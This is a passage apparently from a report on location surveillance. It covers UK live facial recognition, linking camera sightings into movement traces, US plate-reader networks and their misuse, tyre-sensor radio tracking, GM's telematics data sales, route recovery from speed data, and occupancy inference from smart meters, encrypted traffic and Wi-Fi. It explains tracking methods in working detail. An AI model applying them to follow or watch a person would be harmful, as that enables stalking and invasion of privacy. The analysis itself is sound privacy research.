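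The London total comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, and the Croydon figures come from its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The Manchester row is the total for 56 deployments in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). The station figures come from the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

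Even with a low error rate per face, most alerts can be wrong if few wanted people walk past. The station pilot's only alert was false. In Manchester, by contrast, officers confirmed 250 of 263 alerts as correct and two as false, and recorded the other 11 as true but unconfirmed.

None of these totals shows how many wanted people passed unrecognised. To measure that, police would have to know who had walked past, for example by sending volunteers on the watchlist past the cameras. An excellent system could produce the same false alert figures as one with a threshold so strict that it misses most of the people it should find.

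### From separate sightings to a trace

To build a trace, the adversary sorts the matches by time and checks whether one person could have made the journey. Suppose a search for Ruth returns the supermarket at 2.40, a railway station 15 km away at 2.46, and a café near the supermarket at 2.55. Ruth would have had to average 150 km/h to reach the station and 100 km/h to get back. She could have visited both the supermarket and the café in the time available, so the adversary discards the station match. CrossLink's distance test for phones works the same way.

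The test is much weaker when sightings are far apart in time. If Ruth could cross the city in 40 minutes, one reliable sighting can rule out others only within 40 minutes before or after it, which is 80 minutes of a 24-hour day. More true sightings make the test more useful. Sightings of a lookalike who lives in Ruth's neighbourhood are especially hard to rule out, because Ruth could have made nearly all of the same movements.

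Travel times also help the adversary decide where to look next. Chunduri and colleagues represent a camera network as a graph, with a line joining two cameras if a vehicle can travel between them without passing a third. In their example, 150 earlier vehicles left one camera, and 70 went to camera C5, 50 to C3 and 30 to C4. A simple system would search C5 first, since 47% went there, starting from when a vehicle would probably arrive. Their program, TRACER, instead predicts the next camera from the whole route so far, because someone following a popular route may turn where most other traffic doesn't. If the vehicle doesn't appear in a short stretch of video, TRACER lowers the probability it assigns to that camera and may try another.

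TRACER completed searches 3.9 times faster on average than the previous leading system. The tests used simulated camera footage and real GPS routes, so they show how quickly the system can follow something through a camera network, but not how reliably cameras recognise pedestrians.

Person re-identification means following a person when no face is visible, although it need not reveal their name. Software computes a list of numbers from the whole body, which reflects clothing, build and anything the person carries. It can do this when Ruth has her back to the camera, but many people wear similar coats, and she may wear a different one tomorrow. Gait recognition uses the way someone walks, measured over a series of frames. It can still work if she changes her coat, but the camera angle, different shoes or a heavy bag can alter the measurement.

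These weak identifiers become useful when travel time has narrowed the search. Suppose a clothing comparison confuses Ruth with one stranger in 1,000. It would produce about 1,000 false matches in an archive of a million people. If 200 people passed the next camera when she could have arrived, it would produce an average of 0.2 false matches. Clothing can therefore connect two sightings of her face on the same afternoon, even though it would be almost useless for finding her in a city-wide archive.

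Errors build up along such a chain. If each of ten links has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A clear view of Ruth's face at a later camera can confirm that she got there, but not necessarily which route she took.

### Cameras on British streets

The Croydon pilot used cameras on lampposts and other street furniture instead of police vans. There were 15 cameras, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. They covered the north and south ends of the high street. The Metropolitan Police (Met) says it switched them on only while officers were present, over 24 operations. It made each watchlist no more than 24 hours before an operation and deleted it immediately afterwards. Officers made 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 people who passed the cameras.

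In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* set out a plan to put similar cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Crow's Nest lists press reports from October that cameras on Oxford Street would start scanning shoppers in December. The reports describe these cameras as permanent, but the Met said in June that it could move its static cameras as crime patterns change. Campbell-Lange's *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’* reports that the Met had already scanned more than a million faces in Westminster in 2025.

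Fixed cameras matter for tracing people's movements because they can scan the same commuters repeatedly, while a camera van scans whoever passes on one day. As long as police delete non-matches, the system keeps no record of those commuters. If the deletion policy changed, the same cameras could produce a searchable record of people's movements, and nothing in the street would look different.

Councils have also begun to use face recognition, with less publicity. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found it enabled on 130 cameras in Preston and 193 in North Tyneside. Neither council had consulted the public. North Tyneside runs watchlists on all its cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, and a council document lists "track suspicious persons and activity" among the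 purposes.

Preston says it uses a watchlist on only one camera, for people banned from the town hall. That camera is in a centre where residents get help with welfare and benefits, so even a single sighting there may reveal something about a person's finances. Police can also view Preston's live feeds during an investigation. The two councils' watchlists and data-sharing arrangements differ so much that the number of cameras is a poor guide to how much either council discloses.

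### The police case and the critics' case

Police argue that face recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise walk past. The Met says it has made more than 2,000 arrests with live systems since the start of 2024. One woman arrested in Croydon had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. In another case, officers stopped a registered sex offender after an alert and found him with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. The Met says nobody has been arrested because of a false live alert. It won a judicial review of its policy in April 2026.

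The Met's evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker than its evidence that they help officers make arrests. The force reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, but gives no figure for a similar area without cameras. *England*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, notes that the Met had not released the full evaluation. The force told Statewatch it would include information about the pilot in an annual report due around October 2026.

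Critics also object to who is wrongly flagged. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 were of black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, and if 30% were, about 0.2% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because people are more likely to be mistaken for someone who resembles them.

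False matches can have serious consequences even if they are rare. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that campaigners cite a man whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Met's statement, which covers only live alerts. Liberty Investigates reports that a London branch of Sainsbury's paused its own face recognition system in August 2026 after a man was wrongly accused of shoplifting.

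Better accuracy would not answer every objection. Statewatch accepts that arguments about bias caused by inaccuracy will probably weaken as the technology improves, but it also objects to scanning everyone to find a few people. Big Brother Watch (2026) compares a face scan to a fingerprint, which police can't take from someone they don't suspect. Many people may both support the technology and have concerns about it. The Met's commissioner says around 80% of Londoners support the force's use of it, while Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most respondents had concerns.

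A record of movements could do particular harm at protests, since attending one can reveal a political opinion. In May 2026, the Met used live face recognition as part of a protest operation for the first time, in an area that people attending a "Unite the Kingdom" march were likely to pass through. If the live system deleted the non-matches, it kept no list of who attended. But Statewatch points out that police routinely film demonstrations and may search the footage later, so protesters could still be identified.

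Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine* estimated how exposed protesters in New York were to face recognition in 2020. Volunteers mapped the city's cameras, and analysts assumed that police dome cameras could capture a usable face from up to about 120 metres away. On sample routes to protests at Washington Square Park and Times Square, police cameras covered the whole walk. Near the Barclays Center in Brooklyn, they covered about 95% of it. These figures measure where police could have recorded faces, not how often they searched for them. New York police used face recognition in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, but Amnesty says they refused to explain where, when or why they used it in most of those cases.

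### Counting people without following them

A city can measure how busy a square is without recognising anyone. A camera can count the faces or bodies in view, delete the pictures and send only the total. Counting how many people walk from one square to another is harder, because the system has to work out that the same person appeared in both.

Marzani and colleagues propose a way to do this without storing faces or templates. Each camera converts a template into a string of about 128 ones and zeros, arranged so that similar faces give similar strings. The strings from two pictures of Ruth will still differ in a few places. A technique called a fuzzy extractor corrects small differences, so both cameras get the same secret code for her. For this to work, camera A sends camera B helper data designed not to reveal the face.

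Each camera then adds its codes to a Bloom filter, which is a row of m bits that all start at zero. Every code switches k of them to one. Different people can switch on the same bit, so the filter doesn't contain a list of individuals, but the number of ones, t, gives an estimate of how many people it represents:

people ≈ −(m / k) · ln(1 − t / m)

For example, if m is 1,000, k is 2 and 181 bits are on, the estimate is about 100 people. To estimate how many went to both places, the system counts the bits that are on in both filters and applies the same formula. The cameras first encrypt their filters in a way that lets a server do this calculation without decrypting them. Only the client who asked for the count can decrypt the result. After each period, typically five minutes, the cameras discard the unencrypted filters and start again.

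The evidence for this method is preliminary. The researchers relied on earlier work for the encrypted count and tested whether the fuzzy extractor gave the same person the same code. They used eight photographs of each of 130 people, four for each simulated camera. With 128-bit strings and a tolerance of 25%, the extractor succeeded for 99.4% of people and almost never confused strangers. But the test is too small to show how many strangers the system would confuse in a busy city centre, because 130 people at each of two cameras make only about 17,000 possible wrong pairs, while 10,000 at each make about 100 million.

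Encryption also can't hide what a small count reveals. If Ruth is the only person to pass the first camera in five minutes, and the system reports that one person reached the second, anyone who saw her at the first knows she went on to the second. Earlier work by some of the same researchers reduced this risk in quiet places by randomly leaving out some detections, which makes the count less certain.

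## What do cars reveal, from the roadside and through their own data?

Number plates are made for strangers to read, and two correct readings of Ruth's plate match exactly, whereas face recognition software can only estimate whether two pictures show the same person. The vehicle register connects the plate to her name. Many cars also have radio transmitters in their wheels and a mobile connection to their maker, so someone could follow them without a camera.

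### How a plate reader makes a sighting

When Ruth passes the plate reader on the ring road at 8.10, its camera photographs her car. Software finds the plate, converts its characters to text, and stores the text with the time and the camera's position. *NASPLE v3.5* (2026), the UK government's technical standard for British police systems, defines a "read" as an interpretation of a plate with a time and location.

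The system also checks the plate against a watchlist, such as one of stolen cars, and alerts officers if it finds a match. Plate reader networks usually keep non-matches for days or longer, whereas the Croydon face recognition cameras deleted them.

If plate-reading software reads each character correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it reads a seven-character plate correctly about 93% of the time. If it misreads Ruth's plate, that camera's record omits her car and may list a stranger's instead.

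The car's appearance helps to catch such mistakes. Flock's cameras record each passing vehicle's make, colour and unique features as well as its plate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Police can also use these details to find a car without knowing its plate. Fortune (2026) reports that officers can type an ordinary description, such as a colour or a bumper sticker, and search thousands of jurisdictions at once.

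### What a search returns

One town's plate readers record Ruth's car only while it is in that town. But towns all store the plate as text, so software can easily collect every record of her plate from several towns and sort them by time. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share data from Flock's cameras, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

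Nobody publishes an official count of American plate readers. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, puts the total for one supplier, Flock, at more than 100,000. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) puts it at more than 120,000. *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), an article on the campaign site DeFlock The USA, cites a researcher's dataset with 123,638 Flock cameras in service. Volunteers had mapped 133,607 readers from all suppliers by August 2026, 82% of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). In Britain, police can use data from 12,076 camera locations, according to the Home Office's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (2026).

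Flock told the Washington Post that its cameras make roughly 20 billion scans a month, according to the campaign group Young Americans for Liberty. The United States has around 290 million registered vehicles, so that is an average of about 69 scans per vehicle per month, or just over two a day. Someone who commutes through a city with many cameras will be scanned far more often, and some rural drivers will hardly ever be scanned.

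The number of sightings that a search for one car returns is roughly

sightings ≈ r · q · D

where r is the number of readers the car passes each day, q is the share of passes that the readers record correctly, and D is the number of days the operator stores the data. If the readers make no mistakes, q is 1 and the results are:

| Readers passed per day | 7 days stored | 30 days stored | One year stored |
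|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 30 | 365 |
| 2.3 (about the US average for Flock) | 16 | 69 | 840 |
| 10 | 70 | 300 | 3,650 |

Keeping records for longer is especially revealing about habits. If Ruth goes to the clinic every Tuesday, seven days of records cover one visit, which might have been a favour for a friend, but thirty days cover four or five, which suggests a routine.

More closely spaced cameras make it easier to work out where a car stopped. Suppose cameras at either end of the clinic's road recorded Ruth's car at 1.50 and 2.34. The drive between them takes four minutes, so she stopped for about 40 minutes. If the clinic is the only place on that road where people stay so long, the two records reveal her visit, although neither camera covers the clinic. If the cameras were 5 km apart, she could have stopped at any of hundreds of shops, offices and homes.

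In August 2026, Flock said it would cut its standard storage time from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence tied to a case. For the average car in the table, that would leave 16 sightings instead of 69. Rankin and Lauer report that the ACLU called the change potentially "a step in the right direction". But an officer who searches every week and saves the results could still build a long record of a car's movements, and shorter storage doesn't affect live alerts.

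### Solving crimes and spying on partners

Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025, according to Seets. The estimate doesn't show how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. Police credit the cameras with helping to find missing people and track violent suspects, and used them in the search for the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University.

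Police can look for a stolen car without storing other drivers' movements, because they already know the plate and can get a live alert when a camera reads it. The owner also wants them to find the car. In a murder investigation, detectives may not know which car matters until days later, so the system can help them only if it has already stored everyone's movements.

Officers can also use the stored records to track a partner or ex, as the Kentucky officer allegedly did. The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, according to Rankin and Lauer. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents, including wrongful stops and detentions. Both counts omit misuse that was never discovered.

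Audits can help find misuse. In August 2026, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after Flock's optional audit tool flagged improper searches. Flock says it will make the tool mandatory by 1 January 2027, lock out users who search abnormally, and require a case code for each search. Supervisors can check these codes, but a dishonest officer could enter the code of a real case. Robert Frommer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, objects that police would still decide whom to search for, and argues that judges should decide instead. Chuck Wexler, who heads a police research group, thinks communities can balance privacy and crime prevention, but expects them to do so through police departments' own policies rather than through Flock.

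A campaign group cited by Rankin and Lauer counted more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts, or switched cameras off, between January and mid-August 2026.

### Following a car by its tyres

Many countries require new cars to warn the driver when a tyre is soft. Some cars detect this from how fast each wheel turns. Others have a battery-powered sensor in each wheel that measures the pressure and sends it to the car by radio, along with the sensor's ID number. According to a description quoted in The Autopian's *The Signals From Your Car’s Tire Pressure Sensors*, each message lasts about five milliseconds, and a sensor typically sends one every 30 to 120 seconds while the car is moving. The sensor sends the same unencrypted ID number for years, so anyone with a suitable receiver can recognise the wheel again.

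Lizarribar, Scalingi and colleagues (2026), in *Can’t Hide Your Stride*, tested what someone could learn by listening to cars' tyre sensors. For ten weeks they ran five receivers, costing about $100 each, inside buildings near windows that faced roads and car parks, and picked up signals from at least 20,000 cars. The receivers collected more than six million messages, some from over 50 metres away, according to IMDEA Networks' *Your car’s tire sensors could be used to track you* (2026). Unlike a plate reader, a receiver needs no clear view of the car, so its owner can hide it.

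A car with four sensors sends out four unrelated numbers, and the listener has to work out which belong together. The researchers divided time into one-minute windows and noted when they heard each sensor, according to HEAL Security's *Tire Pressure Systems in Toyota, Mercedes, and Other Major Car Brands*. They then compared sensors using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = windows containing both A and B / windows containing A or B

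If receivers detect sensor A in ten windows and sensor B in eight, including six windows with both, then 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 windows have at least one of them, and J is 6/12, or 0.5. A sensor on another car might appear in nine windows but share only one with A, giving a J of 1/18, or about 0.06. The method groups pairs of sensors with high scores, and if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group. It correctly identified all 12 cars whose sensor numbers the researchers had checked in advance.

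A moving car is much easier to detect with the numbers of four of its sensors than with one. A car at 50 km/h crosses a 100-metre stretch in about seven seconds. A sensor that transmits every 30 seconds has about a 24% chance of transmitting in that time. With four sensors transmitting at independent times, the chance that at least one does so is about 67%. In the study, coverage of the cars' presence rose from 40% with one sensor to nearly 100% with four.

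Signals from the volunteers' 12 cars revealed their routines. One car usually arrived at 8.00, left at 17.00 and never appeared on Fridays, so the researchers inferred that its driver worked from home that day. Its sensors also showed a trip at lunchtime. Another car passed again in the evening after its driver had left work. The signals could not show why, but the researchers attributed the trip to a university course nearby. Tyre pressure can also give clues to the type of vehicle and whether it is carrying a heavy load.

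The study shows that someone with a few cheap receivers can learn when particular cars come and go at one site. The receivers covered about one hectare, so the study didn't follow cars across a city. The figure of 20,000 cars is how many a listener could detect, not how many the researchers tracked. The Autopian doubts that a burglar would build a radio network when there are easier ways to tell that someone is out, and notes that roadside cameras already give governments and companies plenty of information. Watching a single household would take much less equipment than following cars across a city, but the watcher would still have to work out which sensors belonged to that household.

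### Changing the identifiers

Vaszary, Slovacek and colleagues, in *Securing Tire Pressure Monitoring System for Vehicular Privacy*, designed sensors that use a new number for every message. The sensor and the car share a secret key, which each uses to scramble the last number into the next one. The car can therefore predict the next number, but the sequence looks random to a listener. If the number only went up by one each time, a listener who heard 1041 followed by 1042 could guess that they came from the same wheel. The researchers left the rest of the message unencrypted because encrypting everything would take more computing.

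They proposed this in 2021, but the sensors in the later study still had fixed numbers. *Can Tire Pressure Sensors Enable Vehicle Tracking?* (2026), by the Cyber-Defence Campus, a Swiss government research centre involved in that study, recommends encryption or identifiers that protect privacy. United Nations rules on car cybersecurity don't cover tyre sensors.

Changing a car's identifiers may not prevent tracking if something else about the car stays the same. Some vehicles broadcast their position and speed to one another to prevent collisions, using temporary identities that change periodically. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) cites research that still tracked up to 80% of these vehicles by also using details such as their size. A listener could similarly use a car's fixed tyre numbers to link its old temporary identity to its new one, just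 as CrossLink uses one of a phone's identifiers to link another.

### Tracking with cameras that belong to someone else

A wireless security camera on a house may encrypt its video, but anyone within radio range can still measure how much data it sends and when. Compressed video mainly contains what has changed since the previous frame, so a passing car produces more data than an empty street. Dong, Eyunni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Sensing*, used these changes in data volume to detect vehicles without seeing the video. Their program, GrayTrack, detects only that some vehicle passed a known camera at about a certain time.

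GrayTrack uses these anonymous detections to fill gaps between sightings from cameras that can identify the car, such as plate readers. It starts with 2,000 guesses about the car's position, called particles. Each moves along the road map at a plausible speed, and different particles take different turnings. When a house camera detects a vehicle, the program gives each particle a weight:

weight ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

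Here d is the particle's distance from the camera, and σ allows for uncertainty about where the vehicle was. If σ is 20 metres, a particle 20 metres away gets a weight of 0.61 and one 60 metres away gets 0.01. The program then copies the particles with high weights and drops most of the others, so its guesses concentrate on routes that pass the camera.

The researchers simulated 120 journeys through an area with 12 identifying sensors around its edge and 15 third-party cameras inside. Adding the third-party cameras reduced the average position error from 92 metres to 37. The share of journeys with an error above 100 metres fell from 36% to 0.3%.

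Those tests had one vehicle moving at a time. With three moving at once, GrayTrack assigned only 63% of the anonymous detections to the right vehicle. Dong and colleagues consider the method relevant to places with little traffic, such as rural roads and the edges of guarded sites, but they have not tested it on real streets. If it works there, people who buy a camera to protect their homes could unknowingly help someone follow a neighbour's car.

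### What the car sends to its maker

A plate reader records a car only when it passes, but telematics can record a whole journey. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, General Motors (GM) collected some drivers' precise positions every three seconds through OnStar, its connected-car service. That is one position about every 42 metres at 50 km/h, and 1,200 positions in an hour's driving. By comparison, Flock's plate readers scan the average American car about twice a day.

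GM marketed OnStar for emergency help, hands-free voice assistance and navigation. It also encouraged buyers to join Smart Driver, which it often presented as a way to assess their own driving. Some customers did not know they had joined, and the FTC alleged that the enrolment process was confusing and misleading. One consent screen offered safety and diagnostics notifications, but anyone who accepted them also had to join Smart Driver, according to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*. GM's talking points also linked Smart Driver to unrelated maintenance notifications, according to the complaint as quoted in iDrop News' *Is Your Car Spying on You?*

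GM's Smart Driver recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. GM sold this data to consumer reporting agencies, including LexisNexis and Verisk, according to CyberInsider. Insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover. One customer complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." GM also sent location data to Wejo and later Jacobs Engineering, according to CyberInsider. It passed this data on almost as soon as it received it and approved sublicences, which let buyers license it to others, according to AGG's *General Motors Settles With the FTC*.

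The FTC announced its complaint and a proposed settlement in January 2025. It received seven public comments and left the order unchanged. The final order dates from 14 January 2026, according to Crooks and Hintze, in *FTC Finalizes Order Against GM and OnStar Over Driver Data*. For five years, it bans GM from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. The FTC also imposed duties that last 20 years:

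- GM must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares their data, with some exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services.
- Drivers must be able to get a copy of their data, ask GM to delete it and opt out of most collection.
- Drivers must be able to switch off precise location where the car has the technology to do so.

The FTC (2026) described further terms in letters to commenters. GM must delete data that it collected without express consent and ask companies that received such data to do the same. It must also set a storage schedule and keep a public web page that names the companies collecting or receiving the data.

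An insurers' association and a trade group for data companies wanted the FTC to drop the five-year ban. Both groups said the ban would harm consumers, and the insurers added that it would limit competition in insurance priced by how people drive. The FTC replied that drivers could still send data directly to their insurers through a phone app or a device in the car. One member of the public wanted stricter terms, including outside audits with published results. The FTC said the order already contained several of his suggestions, but the terms it listed include GM's own compliance reports rather than published outside audits.

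The order applies only to GM, and its five-year ban covers only sharing data with consumer reporting agencies. GM can still share location data with other companies if the driver consents. The exception for emergencies is useful because a car can call for help after a crash without its maker selling a record of every journey.

### Recovering a route from speed

Some insurers offer discounts to people who let them monitor their driving. An insurer could collect speeds without coordinates and say that it doesn't track location. Researchers at Rutgers University tested whether speeds can still reveal where someone drove, using a method called elastic pathing that combines them with a road map and the journey's starting point. An insurer usually knows the starting point, since many journeys begin at the customer's home.

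The method first calculates how far the car has gone by adding up each speed multiplied by the time until the next reading:

distance = Σ vᵢ · Δt

It then looks for a route that fits the changes in speed. Suppose Ruth drives 1 km from home, slows to 15 km/h, drives another 2.5 km at up to 50 km/h, and stops. The map shows a junction 1 km from her home. She probably turned there, since she would have had little reason to slow down so much to go straight on. The road to the right ends after 800 metres, which leaves the road to the left, and the clinic is 2.5 km along it.

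Speed readings contain errors. If they are 2% too high, the calculated distance is 70 metres too long after 3.5 km, and the turns no longer line up with the map. Elastic pathing therefore stretches or shrinks parts of the path so that the places where the driver slowed down fall at junctions. A route that needs less adjustment is a better match.

The method found the destination to within 250 metres on 14% of journeys, so one trip usually reveals little, but repeated trips to the same place can reveal more. If each of 20 trips had an independent 14% chance of success, the method would get at least two right about 79% of the time. Those correct estimates would be close together, so they would stand out if the wrong ones were scattered. But the chances are not really independent, because a route that produces a wrong estimate once may do so every time.

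The angle of the steering wheel, like speed, can reveal a route. A later method that used it reached 71% accuracy without knowing where the journey began. Removing coordinates from driving data therefore makes tracking harder, but does not make the data anonymous. A safer design would calculate a driving score inside the car and send the insurer only a monthly total.

### When stored journeys leak

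A car maker that stores records of its customers' journeys can expose those records by mistake. In December 2024, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data on about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas accessible online, including precise locations for about 460,000 of them. In a passage that The Autopian quotes, Lizarribar and colleagues describe a breach at four large European car brands that let researchers observe police officers, military officials and people visiting medical facilities.

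A month later, the security researcher Sam Curry described a flaw in a website for Subaru employees that had let him and a colleague look up a year of a car's location history. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report. In both cases, the manufacturer had already collected the locations, so an attacker didn't need to put a sensor near a car. Better security would have prevented both, and storing fewer journeys would have limited the damage.

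### When the car is not the person

The trace of Ruth's car can differ from her own movements. If she lends it to Tom on Saturday, a plate reader still links his journey to her name. If she travels in his car, the trace of her own car still places it at home. When two drivers in a household share one car, its trace mixes their movements, and a hire car's trace mixes those of successive renters.

Habits can help to distinguish between people who share a car. If Ruth makes 80% of the journeys in her car and Tom borrows it only at weekends, Ruth is much more than 80% likely to be driving when the car is seen on a Tuesday, and less than 80% likely on a Saturday. Other data can also identify the driver, such as a phone connected to the car or a face recorded where it stops.

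Even when Ruth is driving, the car shows only where she parked, and she may then walk to a clinic, a shop or a friend's flat. The distance between the parked car and the driver's destination is often smallest at home, where many people park outside or in their own drive. John Krumm's study used drivers' car traces to find where they lived. In a city centre, hundreds of destinations may be within a few minutes' walk of the same parking space.

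## What does a smart home reveal about who is there and when?

Devices inside Ruth's flat are better evidence that she is in than a car parked outside, because she may have gone out on foot. Her electricity supplier and her neighbours already know where the flat is, but from its devices they can also learn whether anyone is in, who, in which room and at what hours. A jealous ex may want to know who stayed the night, whereas a burglar may need to know only whether the flat is empty.

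### Reading a day from the electricity meter

People switch things on when they are at home, so an occupied home usually uses more electricity. This interests companies that sell automatic heating and lighting, because motion sensors are expensive to install in every home, while the electricity supplier has already fitted a meter (*How good is good enough?*, 2015).

In France, smart meters record a home's total consumption every 30 minutes. Brilland, Matheron and colleagues (2023), in *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption*, developed a way to find the periods when a home is empty from readings like these. Suppose Ruth's meter keeps the same schedule and records this on Tuesday:

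| Time | Each half-hour reading | What was running |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 7.00 | 0.05 kWh | Fridge and standby |
| 7.00 to 7.30 | 1.27 kWh | Shower for eight minutes, lights |
| 7.30 to 8.00 | 0.21 kWh | Kettle, lights |
| 8.00 to 18.00 | 0.05 kWh | Fridge and standby |
| 18.00 to 18.30 | 0.22 kWh | Kettle, lights |
| 18.30 to 19.00 | 1.05 kWh | Oven |
| 19.00 to 23.00 | 0.12 kWh | Television, lights |
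| 23.00 to midnight | 0.05 kWh | Fridge and standby |

Software can look for changes in the usual level of consumption, then classify each period between changes as occupied or empty. The readings are the same when Ruth is out as when she is asleep, so the software also needs the time of day and her past routine. Brilland and colleagues also search for regular cycles and spikes, which a fridge or a timed water heater can produce in an empty home.

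A more detailed method, appliance separation, splits the total into individual appliances. In its simplest form, it treats the total power at time t as

P(t) = P₀ + Σ sᵢ(t) · wᵢ

Here P₀ is the constant background, wᵢ is the power of appliance i, and sᵢ(t) is 1 when that appliance is on and 0 when it is off. The software looks for the combination of appliances that best fits the total. With a reading every second, Ruth's shower is easy to recognise as a jump of 9,000 watts that lasts eight minutes. In half-hour readings it is only an extra 1.2 kWh, the same as a 2,400-watt heater running for the whole half hour. Knowing which appliance is on helps show whether someone is home, since a shower needs a person but a dishwasher can start on a timer.

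One of the main test datasets comes from six Swiss households. Over eight months, researchers recorded the homes' electricity use every second and used motion sensors or residents' entries on a tablet to track who was in. *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data* (2023) averaged the electricity readings over each hour and used 449 days from five of the homes. It labelled each hour as occupied or empty, depending on which lasted longer, so a 20-minute trip to the shop doesn't count as an absence.

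The accuracy of occupancy detection depends heavily on the setting. *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) cites an accuracy of about 94% from a research centre that metered the devices on employees' desks. Detecting occupancy there is easier than in a home, where several people share the appliances. In tests on homes in Italy and Austria, *GREEND* (2014) found that occupancy estimates agreed well with residents' habits but were rather inaccurate when the residents were inactive. Accuracy figures for homes also need a baseline, because a program that always answers "occupied" is right 75% of the time if someone is in for 18 hours a day.

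### What encrypted traffic gives away

Ruth's television encrypts its data, so a neighbour can't see which film she is watching. But the neighbour can measure how much data the television receives and when. If it receives a few kilobytes a minute on standby and 40 megabytes a minute during a film, the neighbour can tell when the film starts and stops.

Earlier studies inferred activities from such traffic using machine learning trained on data from similar devices. In *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a neighbour with ordinary computing skills could do this without training data. They monitored a real five-room flat with 10 to 12 wireless devices for three weeks, using three small computers and simple scripts.

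The researchers first identified the devices. A device's radio address usually begins with a code for its manufacturer, and some devices broadcast their model name over Bluetooth. The researchers then used the volume of traffic to classify each device as active, idle or off. On one day, the resident's phone was off until 5.00, exchanged only background data until 9.00, and was then in steady use for an hour and a half.

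Signal strength at the three receivers gave a rough direction to each device. The direction was right for four of the six stationary devices tested, and the researchers think walls and wiring distorted the signals from the other two. The phone's direction changed as the resident carried it between rooms.

Together, these clues revealed the resident's routine. Steady laptop traffic while the phone stayed in the same area meant the resident was working at home, and television and games console traffic meant they had finished work for the day. On some weekday mornings, phone and laptop traffic dropped together, which showed when the resident was regularly out. When two guests stayed overnight, two unfamiliar phones appeared on the network, and their traffic showed when the guests slept.

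The receivers were in the flat's own living room, which represented a neighbour's room, so a real neighbour might get weaker signals. Results from one flat also can't show how often the same reasoning would be wrong in other homes.

### Estimating a position from encrypted video

GrayTrack, the program described earlier, detects a passing vehicle from a security camera's encrypted traffic. *Tracking without Seeing* (Yetim, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimated a vehicle's whole path from the encrypted traffic of four cameras at known positions.

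If the background is still, the amount of data a camera sends depends largely on how big the moving object looks. For a ball of radius r, straight ahead at a distance z that is much greater than r, the area of its image is approximately

area ≈ π r² f² / z²

where f is the camera's focal length. Doubling the distance cuts the area to a quarter. One camera therefore gives a clue to how far away the object is, but many positions would fit. Several cameras looking from different directions narrow these down, much as several distances locate a dating app user.

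The researchers' program, GraySense, learns this relationship from journeys whose true positions are known. It first works out which packets belong to the same video frame and adds up their sizes. A second neural network then estimates the position from the frame sizes of all four cameras and its memory of earlier frames.

In simulated journeys through a road junction, the average error was 2.33 metres, about half the length of the smallest vehicle, compared with 0.78 metres with access to the video itself. In another test, the system had video from one camera but only encrypted traffic from three others. When the vehicle was out of the first camera's view, using the encrypted traffic cut the average error from 27 metres to 3.7.

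GraySense was tested on one vehicle at a time, against a largely still background, with identical cameras that stayed in the same positions after training. It has not tracked a person through a home, where a second person or a dog could change the picture at the same time. But detecting whether someone is home doesn't require tracking their path. Yetim and colleagues cite earlier work that detected people's movement from encrypted video traffic, so an indoor camera's traffic could help a burglar learn when the home is quiet.

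### How bodies change Wi-Fi signals

Wi-Fi can reveal someone who isn't carrying a device, because radio waves bounce off people as well as walls and furniture. Many modern routers aim their signals at each device, a technique called beamforming. To do this, the router sends a known test signal, and the device sends back a compressed description of how the signal arrived. This description, called beamforming feedback, changes when Ruth walks across the room. It is unencrypted, so anyone within range can record it without the Wi-Fi password.

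*Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this feedback to detect whether anyone was in a building. Its program, LeakyBeam, first checks for the large changes caused by movement. If it finds none, it checks for the small, regular changes caused by breathing. The researchers collected 49 hours of data using eight routers in nine settings. From 20 metres away, LeakyBeam detected people 82.7% of the time when they were present and correctly reported an empty building 96.7% of the time. At 25 metres, accuracy fell sharply because the receiver missed too many packets.

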